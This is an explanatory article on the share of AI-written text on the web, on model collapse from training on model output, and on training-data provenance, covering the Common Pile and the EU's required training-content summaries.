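Visokay and colleagues applied the same reasoning with a larger statistical model that lets error rates differ between kinds of page. To measure how often Open Pangram raises false alarms, they ran it on crawls from 2019 to 2021, when the web had almost no AI-written text. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so the researchers suspect that page templates caused them. To check that these were false alarms,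 they ran Pangram's newer paid detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. On the test collections used instead, Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts that involved AI, depending on the collection, but only 36% of those in other languages. The non-English test texts came from models of around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample were in languages the tests didn't cover. The 17% estimate for non-English pages is therefore the weakest of the main results.

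The 95% interval for the overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is too narrow because it assumes that the detector's false-alarm rate changed at most once after 2021. When Visokay and colleagues let the rate drift gradually in a trial on a smaller sample, the estimate for the latest crawls fell to between 9% and 22%. The data fitted both assumptions about equally well. False alarms might have become more common if, for example, people had begun to write like chatbots. About a quarter is still the best available estimate for pages of this length, but the true figure could be several points lower.

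### A second opinion from a different detector

Three of the four groups relied mainly on detectors from one company. Dolezal and colleagues used Pangram's paid service. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text, but on single web pages it turned out to be little better than chance. If Pangram's detectors have a fault in common, agreement between these studies would not reveal it. (Pangram gave both of these groups free use of its service, and both say it had no part in their research decisions.)

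The result from He and colleagues is useful because they used Binoculars throughout. Binoculars scores a text by how predictable its words are to a pair of language models, since text written by one model tends to be predictable to others. To make up for its mistakes on single pages, they scored 15 pages from each site, each with a reasonable amount of prose, and classified the site as a whole. When tested on sites from 2014, this method wrongly classified only about 0.12% of them as mostly AI-written. One of these sites hosted the text of the Bible, which is very predictable to language models because it appears so often in their training data.

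By this method, the share of mostly AI-written sites rose from 2.0% of those that first appeared in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025. It then fell to 20.9% for 2026, though this may not be a real decline. He and colleagues generated test sites with several models released in 2026, and Binoculars missed every site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat their figures as minimums. Pangram's paid detector recognised all 67 sites they had made with a newly updated commercial website builder, but they estimate that running the detector on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

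The four studies don't settle the exact share of AI-written text, but they all indicate that it has increased. Two detectors that work in different ways both found almost no AI-written text before ChatGPT and a steep rise afterwards.

### Commercial sites and little-linked sites

AI-written text is much more common on commercial sites than on university and government sites. The two groups that broke down their results by web address ending found different levels of AI-written text but ranked the types of site in the same order.

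| Address ending | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Some of this difference comes from language and page length. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted for these and for how well linked the sites were, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from about 24 points to 19. The adjustment is unreliable for government sites because few of them resemble the typical commercial page closely enough to compare directly.

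AI-written text is also more common on domains with fewer links from well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by a score based on these links, similar to the one Common Crawl uses to choose pages. In the top group, which has about one domain in 100,000 and includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, an estimated 11.6% of pages contain AI-written text. The estimate is 27.5% for the bottom group, which has nine tenths of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Common Crawl's preference for well-linked sites therefore keeps some AI-written text out of the archive, though it was never meant to filter pages by who wrote them.

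The two least-linked groups hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021, only a little more than their share.

For training, the share of words written by AI matters more than the share of pages, and it may be higher. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI-written text, about twice the figure for shorter pages. However, a page counts as AI-written even if a person wrote the first draft and a model edited it.

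Most of the sites that publish mainly AI-written text appear to be run for money. In a study by He and colleagues, 80% of these sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertisements or a paid service, compared with 60% of other sites. The largest group the researchers traced to one owner had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

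Old domains can host AI-written text. CGS.org belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997, and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an attacker could take control of old links by buying a lapsed domain, but here new owners seem to have used old domains just to publish generic articles. On other sites, the change was harder to see. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and the same topics, but its articles became shorter and more formulaic after ChatGPT's release.

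### Whether AI-written pages are worse

Detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, which doesn't settle whether the text is accurate. A doctor may use a chatbot to tidy up correct advice, and a person may write nonsense without one. Of the four groups, only Dolezal and colleagues tested the effect on quality. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they compared the AI-written share of new websites with several measures of the sites' content.

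The study found that texts were more similar in meaning, on average, in months with more AI-written text. To measure similarity, it used a program that turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Across the whole period, AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were. They were also more cheerful, with an average score for positive tone of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

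To test accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model pick out up to five checkable claims from each website and recruited 50 people online to look for evidence for or against them. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI-written text. False claims were slightly rarer in months with more AI-written text (a correlation of −0.19), but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

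This is weak evidence that AI-written pages are as accurate as others. With 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a modest effect. It also compared whole months, and other things about the web changed over those three years. Directly comparing error rates on AI-written and human-written pages about the same subjects would give stronger evidence. Still, the result conflicts with the view of most of the Americans surveyed for the same study, who believed they were coming across false information more often as AI-written text spread.

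Most of those surveyed also thought that individual writing styles were disappearing. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant sign of this, though they measured style only by the three-letter sequences that texts shared.

The loss of variety may matter to developers even where the facts are right, because later models learn from these pages. Researchers who study how people use language need to know whether a person wrote the text at all.

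### The end of wordfreq

Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a free dataset of how often words occur in more than 40 languages. According to 404 Media, it drew on Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, and academics used it to study how language changes. The data ran up to 2021, and in 2024 Speer announced that there would be no more updates.

Speer explained in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the updates stopped mainly because generative AI had polluted the data. Speer doubted that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". One example was "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that, by one analysis, the word's overall frequency had risen about tenfold.

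Even the latest estimates put AI-written text well below half of the web, and in 2024 it was much rarer, so Speer's decision may look premature. But a small amount of AI-written text can badly distort the count for an uncommon word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use "delve" 5 times per million words and a chatbot uses it 200 times. If 5% of the text comes from the chatbot, the average is

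0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 14.75

or almost three times the human rate. For a word such as "the", which both use about equally often, the same 5% would make no visible difference.

Later counts partly support Speer. Bestvater and colleagues measured words and punctuation typical of AI writing in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. They also report that a list of typical AI words, including "delve", more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and 2026. That comparison is less convincing because nearly all of the increase had happened by early 2024, when detectors flagged few pages. The starting figure also comes from crawls in early 2023, which could have contained few pages published since ChatGPT's release.

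Speer had other reasons for stopping besides AI-written text. Twitter, by then called X, no longer made its data available, and Reddit had begun selling its archives at a price that Speer thought only OpenAI would pay. Speer also objected to the AI industry and did not want to help it. Collecting text in bulk had once seemed harmless, but people now reasonably suspected that anyone who did it was training a model on their work.

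### Text from before ChatGPT

Speer left the old data online, and it remains a usable record of language up to 2021. Other researchers also use old web text as examples of human writing. He et al. took 10,000 sites from an October 2014 crawl, and Visokay et al. used old crawls to measure false alarms.

There is plenty of this text. The 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 hold roughly 48 billion saved pages long enough for a detector, although many are repeat copies. Google got 156 billion tokens for C4 from a single crawl of that period. Common Crawl's record of when it saved a page is good evidence of the page's age, because a page saved in 2020 existed in 2020. The date printed on a page is less reliable. An owner can rewrite an article without changing its date, and He and colleagues discarded 2.5% of the pages they tried to date because the dates were clearly wrong.

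But old text doesn't cover later laws, medicines, software or events, and wordfreq doesn't include words coined since 2021. Human authorship also doesn't make text accurate or representative. The crawl behind C4 already contained spam and machine-translated patents, and it had very few pages from countries such as Nigeria. Those gaps are now permanent, because nobody can collect pages that the crawler missed and that have since disappeared.

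Developers who want recent human writing could use a detector as a filter, but it would let a good deal through. In one of its English tests, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI-generated texts, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English pages. If those rates held today, a filter applied to English pages, of which about 33% are AI-written, would leave

(0.33 × 0.28) / (0.33 × 0.28 + 0.67 × 0.955) ≈ 0.13

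so about one page in eight would still be AI-written. The human-written pages it discarded would not be a random selection either. Among the old English pages, the detector wrongly flagged 5.2% of those on .com sites but only 2.2% of those on .edu sites.

Dolezal and colleagues expect that detection may become less reliable as models change. They suggest that writers publish their text with a cryptographic record that would let readers verify that a person wrote it. A crawler could save that record with the page, but pages already online would still have none.

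## Model collapse: what happens when models train on model output

Detectors miss some AI-written text, so anyone who trains a model on recent web pages is training it partly on the output of earlier models. The new model's output also reaches the web, where later models may be trained on it. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can build up over these rounds. It can happen without an attacker, even if each model fits its training data as closely as a finite sample allows.

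### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. A program starts with 100 measurements from a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has two parameters, the mean and the variance, or average squared distance from the mean. The program estimates both from the measurements, discards the measurements, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeats.

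The standard method of estimation, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the data most probable. For a bell curve, this gives the average of the points as the mean, and their average squared distance from that average as the variance. The variance comes out slightly too small, because the average of a sample lies closer to the sample's own points than the true mean does. If the true variance is σ² and there are n points, the expected shortfall is σ²/n, so the expected estimate is

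σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

The next round starts from this smaller variance and shrinks it by the same factor. With 100 points a round, the share left after 100 rounds is on average

(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 10,000 points a round, the loss over 100 rounds would be only 1%.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still eventually falls to zero. The errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% overestimate followed by a 10% underestimate leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the variance. The variance shrinks in most sequences of models but grows very large in a few, which keeps the average from falling. After 100 rounds with 100 points each, the median sequence keeps about 36% of its variance with the corrected estimate and about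 13% with maximum likelihood.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore proposes defining collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models. This definition seems right for large language models, since no developer can afford to train many sequences and average the results.

### Why rare cases disappear first

In the original bell curve, about 1 value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Once the variance has dropped to 37% of its original value, the fitted curve produces values that far from the mean only about once in 1.4 million draws, ignoring any drift in the mean. The share of values within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 90%, so someone who looked only at typical output might notice nothing wrong.

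Categories can vanish altogether. In an example from Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, and a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. The chance that the sample has no red hats is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A model that copies the proportions in a sample with no red hats never produces a red hat, so a later model trained only on its output can't learn that red hats exist. The chance of losing the blue hats in the same way is 1 in 10⁴⁰.

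Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a model that only counts words forgets a word after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus of the same size, compared with under 1% for a word that occurs five times. Real language models can give some probability to a phrase they have never seen, so they should forget less abruptly. Still, a fact recorded on only one web page, such as the founding date of a small village, is most at risk.

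### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known when *Nature* published their paper in July 2024. They took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process until nine generations had trained on generated text. They ran the experiment five times.

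They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 on real Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. The models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34, but still much better than 115, so they had learned a good deal about the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

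The text samples look more dramatic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Such repetition is a common fault in small models, so the researchers tried penalising it, and the perplexity doubled.

The first model assigned increasingly high probability to most of the text from later generations, which fits the loss of rare cases. But later generations also produced more sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. These were new errors, which each generation passed on to the next.

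Two features of the experiment probably made the decline faster than it would be in practice. The generating program searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, which discards unusual wording. In the first version, each model also trained only on its predecessor's output, whereas a real developer would still have the older text. But the prompts came from real articles in every generation, which should have kept the models closer to the original. The researchers did not try training models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

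### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each model's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each round, they used the latest model to generate a new dataset of the same size. The error on held-out original stories rose with every round when they replaced the old data with the new, but stayed level or fell when they kept both.

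Accumulated data also gives later models more to train on, which alone could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained other models on equally large datasets made up only of the previous model's output. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

They could prove why in a simpler case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds fresh noise to the generated data. If that data replaces everything else, each round's noise adds fully to the error. If the data accumulates, round i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the total, and because the error is a squared quantity, its noise counts for only 1/i². The total error, as a multiple of the first model's error, is then

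1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. For the intermediate case, with growing amounts of purely synthetic data, the terms are roughly 1/i and the sum has no upper limit.

| Rounds | Newest synthetic data only | Growing amounts of synthetic data only | Original data plus all synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
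| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By round 100, real data makes up just 1% of the accumulated set, and the error is still bounded. This is a strong argument against the claim that collapse is inevitable. But the synthetic data still does harm, because the last model is 63% worse than the first despite training on 100 times as much data. If all of that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value.

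GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language test was synthetic. The stories are also written at a kindergarten reading level, so they contain few of the rare facts and unusual phrases that collapse should remove first. In a test on photographs of faces, where the original data was real, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

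Developers can't let training sets grow forever, because computing power costs money. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample. The models got worse gradually, a result between those of the two earlier set-ups.

### When more data stops helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard by asking whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. In the regression problems they analysed, it can stop improving even if only one example in 1,000 is synthetic. The 2024 preprint gave the figure as one in 100.

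A much simpler problem than theirs shows how so little can matter. Someone estimates an average from N numbers with variance σ². A fixed share p of the numbers comes from a faulty model whose own average is off by b. The expected squared error is about

σ²/N + p²b²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If p is 0.1% and b equals σ, the two terms are equal at a million numbers, and beyond that point more data from the same mixture helps little. If p is 10%, they are equal at only 100 numbers.

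This sort of collapse puts a lower limit on the error of Dohmatob and colleagues' models, which is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found. The limit matters little if it is low enough, and in the example above, an error of one millionth of the variance would bother hardly anyone. More accurate synthetic data also lowers the limit, because it makes b smaller.

AI-written text already makes up far more than a thousandth of the web, perhaps a quarter of longer pages. Language models have kept improving as this share has grown, so AI-written text has not caused a sudden failure. But better training methods and more computing power could easily hide a smaller loss in quality, and the two effects are hard to separate without training a comparable model on clean data.

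### Eight meanings of one word

By 2025 researchers disagreed about whether the same results showed a model had collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. They also forecast some of the outcomes, assuming that developers keep their old data, add to it and continue improving their filters.

| What the definition counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
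|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error on real data | will not happen |
| Any rise in average error | none given |
| Average error that grows without limit | will not happen |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | no present threat of total collapse |
| A change in how much additional data helps | may happen |
| Whole types of content that vanish or blur together | some loss, extent unclear |
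| Rare cases that vanish | some loss, extent unclear |
| New content unlike anything in the real data | none given |

One dispute was over whether an image generator had collapsed when its error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

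Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the Wikipedia experiment, using its 2023 preprint. Perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. They argue that this is not collapse as the preprint defined it, which was the loss of rare cases followed by the blurring of different types of content. The experiment does meet the last definition in the table, because later models produced text the first model would never have produced. The criticism is fair under the preprint's own definitions, but a model whose perplexity on real text is up to 50% higher has still got worse, which is enough for the second definition in the table.

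Their forecast about total collapse comes from the simple word-counting model. The number of rounds until only one word survives grows with the dataset, and with perhaps a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. But in the same model, a word that occurs only once can disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the loss of rare material is a real threat that may harm minority groups most. They think the more dramatic predictions have drawn attention away from it.

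Schaeffer and Kazdan had a stake in the argument because both had worked on studies of accumulating data. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a survey of the literature, notes the dispute over definitions but concludes that collapse is real and has a sound theoretical basis.

### One real data point

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026) announced that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The underlying study had just come out in *Physical Review Letters*. Its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), makes a narrower claim.

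They studied exponential families, a class of distributions that a fixed set of averages describes completely. The class includes the bell curve and the coin toss, which is described by the share of heads alone. In the closed version of the loop, a program tosses a simulated coin many times, measures the share of heads, sets the next coin to match, and repeats. The share wanders at random until some round comes up all heads or all tails, and after that it can never change. If the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, 60% of such sequences will end with a coin that always lands heads, and the rest with one that always lands tails.

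If every round also includes one toss of the real coin, the sequence can no longer get stuck, because the real coin will eventually land on the missing side. Jangjoo and colleagues showed that this works however many simulated tosses accompany the real one, which is surprising because one data point among millions would normally make no difference.

But escaping collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, their formula predicts that every share of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely in the long run. Keeping the share mostly within ten percentage points of 50% would take about 50 real tosses per round. The model does worse on rare outcomes. If the real coin lands heads 1% of the time, one real toss per round leaves the model's share of heads below 0.1% almost nine tenths of the time.

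The researchers also found that regularisation, a common technique that pulls parameters towards values chosen in advance, sometimes prevents collapse without any real data. It worked in a model of interacting magnetic particles but failed for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. Adding one outside data point per round was enough to prevent collapse in both cases they worked through, but they say the effect of outside data depends on the model and the data's source.

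Large language models differ from these distributions in two important ways. Every coin toss gives information about the coin's only parameter, but a real web page about mushrooms does not help a model recover a forgotten fact about a village. Neural networks also have so many parameters that different settings can produce the same output, and the proof does not cover that case. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, a news article from Marsili's institute in Trieste, describes the result as a starting point for studying neural networks. King's College London reports some evidence of similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and says the team hopes to test larger networks. For now, the study supports the general advice to keep adding real data, but it does not show how much a language model needs.

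### Unlabelled web text and synthetic data made on purpose

All these experiments use unchecked generated data, and much of the AI-written text on the web is probably unchecked too. A developer who collects it usually doesn't know which model wrote a page, what the prompt was, or whether anyone corrected the result. *Language Generation with Replay*, a theoretical paper on collapse, says developers respond by cleaning their data, watermarking model output, adopting policies on synthetic data, or ignoring the issue.

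The web also mixes the output of many companies' models, while most experiments train a model on its own output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the long-term effects of models training on each other's output. One model's output might supply information that another model has lost, but this helps little if all the models have lost the same information.

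Ordinary filters may make the problem worse. The examples of good text used to train Dolma 3's quality classifier were mainly chatbot answers and conversations, so the classifier may give higher scores to pages that a chatbot wrote.

Training on text from before ChatGPT can avoid model collapse. Burden and colleagues compare this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments value because it is free of fallout. The researchers worry that companies with large stores of old data will have a lasting advantage over newcomers. This is less of a problem for web pages than for private material such as e-mails, because anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots.

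A developer who generates training data on purpose has more control and can choose the model and prompts, record which items are synthetic, and delete a bad batch. Often the generator also works from a real document, as it did for many of the trillions of synthetic tokens that DatologyAI made for Arcee's Trinity models. When a model rephrases a page, the facts come from the page, so information from outside the model still enters the training data. Trinity is good evidence that developers can train a working model with a great deal of synthetic text, though measuring what that text contributed would require a second model trained without it. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model on synthetic data alone.

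Checking can make generated data better than the model that produced it. Say that a model answers 60% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a checking program accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

A new model trained on the accepted answers learns from data that is 93% correct. The gain comes from the checker, which supplies information the first model didn't have.

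Checking can also remove rare material. If half of the problems are easy and the model solves 90% of those but only 5% of the hard ones, even a perfect checker leaves a dataset in which only about one problem in nineteen is hard. The next model would train on few examples of what it most needs to learn. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, 2025) analyses training on synthetic data with this kind of outside help, and reports that models improved when labelling effort went to the most difficult examples.

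The side effects of training on synthetic data can be hard to predict. For example, synthetic mathematics problems raised Olmo 3's score on one benchmark but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge.

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can so easily verify the claims in most web text. If a rephrasing model were given the page that says cooked death caps are safe, it would probably repeat the claim in fluent new wording that deduplication would not catch.

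## The Common Pile and the EU's training-data summaries: stating where data came from

When a model rephrases a web page containing a false claim about mushrooms, a developer can trace the claim to that page only if someone recorded the text's source. Researchers have tried for years to make such records routine.

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset write a document explaining why they built it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is good for. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its test results and recommended uses. Answering the form's more than fifty questions takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes datasheets for three popular datasets, including the Adult income table, but introduces shorter "data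 briefs" because writing full datasheets for many more would have required too many resources. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions about security. Users can also ignore the answers. LAION approved LAION-5B for academic research only in its datasheet, but companies trained image generators on LAION's data anyway.

The Data Provenance Initiative had outsiders write the records instead. For its 2023 audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, annotators guided by legal and AI experts traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues cite the audit when they warn that much of the data online has missing, ambiguous or wrong licence information.

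### Eight terabytes of openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues asked whether a developer could train a good language model without using anyone's work against their wishes. To find out, EleutherAI and its partners spent two years collecting the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted text in the public domain, where nobody holds the copyright, and openly licensed text, which the owner lets anyone use, change and share for any purpose. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or altered versions.

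| Material | Amount | Reason for treating it as open |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 6.3 million in the largest set | licence recorded with each paper |
| US government documents | 2.7 million | US law gives federal employees' official writing no copyright |
| Books | almost 300,000 from two large digital collections | expired copyright, or a library's own records |
| Smaller wikis | about 330,000 | licence recorded in an archive |
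| YouTube transcripts | 1.1 million videos | people chose over 2,000 channels that publish original material |
| Web pages | 537 sites | people checked each site's licence |

The Common Pile also has patents, court decisions, computer code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of help forums.

The licence on a text is often wrong. In "licence laundering", someone republishes a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to give. For example, a YouTube user might upload a television documentary and mark it as free to reuse. Kandpal and colleagues left out the research-paper catalogue OpenAlex and a Kaggle dataset of posts from the forum Hacker News, among other sources, because they weren't confident that the licences came from the owners. They also removed wikis that seemed to contain a lot of copied material, such as song lyrics.

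A dataset's licence may cover only the compilation. Dolma, for example, has an open licence, but the people who wrote the web pages in it keep their copyright. Kandpal and colleagues therefore did not count such datasets as openly licensed. They also excluded text generated by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

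To find openly licensed web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons licences. The licence on a page may cover only a photograph and not the text around it, so people checked the 1,000 sites with the most matching text and kept only the 537 where the licence covered all of the writing.

Nobody could do this for the whole web. At ten minutes a site, the 33.6 million domains in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl would take 5.6 million hours, or 2,800 years of full-time work. Even the Common Pile may contain some laundered text, and a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book.

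### How models trained on the Common Pile compared

Kandpal and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their training data. Each had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens of text. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed datasets on all seven benchmarks. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, scored highest on most of the benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on two tests of school and scientific knowledge.

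Models trained on the Common Pile did much worse than models trained on unlicensed web text on some tests of common sense, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links scores on the story-ending test to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. EleutherAI's blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* attributes FineWeb's lead to its larger pool of text, which let its makers be choosier.

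The team then trained two models with seven billion parameters. Comma v0.1-1T, trained on one trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and was especially good at programming. Comma v0.1-2T, trained on two trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama 2. The comparison models came out in 2023 and 2024, so newer training methods may explain some of Comma's success, which makes the experiment with small models better evidence about the data.

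Open text is also scarce. For the longer run, the team repeated some sources as many as 16 times, though a mixture designed for that run might have needed less repetition. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than the team's model on most benchmarks.

Other teams have since published collections. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources, less than 1% of the amount Arcee used for Trinity Large. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection about as large as the Common Pile that covers more languages. Kandpal and colleagues had objected that Common Corpus does not keep licence details for every document. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds instruction and reasoning data to text from sources its title calls "permissive-first".

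### The EU's form, field by field

EleutherAI and its partners chose to record their sources. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, even if anyone can download the models for free. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary, which covers every stage of training.

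| Section | What providers must state | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | provider, model and any model it builds on; release date; languages; latest collection date; amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three ranges | exact amounts and the mixture of sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | names of datasets that supply 3% or less of the public data of their type |
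| 2.2 Private datasets | whether they licensed data from its owners, and of what type; names of other private datasets if publicly known | the owners' names; names of datasets not publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled data | names, purposes and behaviour of their crawlers; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | individual pages and the other 90% of domains |
| 2.4 User data | whether they trained on conversations with the model or data from their other services | how much they used |
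| 2.5 Synthetic data | which models generated it | how much they used |
| 2.6 Other data | a description, for example of scanned books | individual works |
| 3. Processing | how they respect copyright owners' refusals and remove illegal content | trade secrets about their methods |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two providers can tick the same box even if one has thousands of times as much data as the other. Open Future had proposed its own version of the form, and its critique, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of exact figures.

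The 3% rule allows providers to leave some large datasets unnamed. A provider who trains on ten trillion tokens of public text does not have to name a dataset of less than 300 billion tokens, so C4, with 156 billion, could go unnamed.

Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider who uses it must name it and link to it, but does not have to list the websites in it. The 10% rule covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had others crawl on its behalf.

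The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot supply the information. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials check whether a provider has filled in the form properly, but don't check whether it used a particular work.

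In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Reading the published summaries

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and one similar document, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. It graded each document on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider gave a contact address.

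The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The initiative had filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. It got full marks for its account of public datasets, which lets readers find and inspect the data.

Microsoft's "data summary" for Phi-4, a small language model, received grades of D and F. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document had no section on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft intended it as the official summary.

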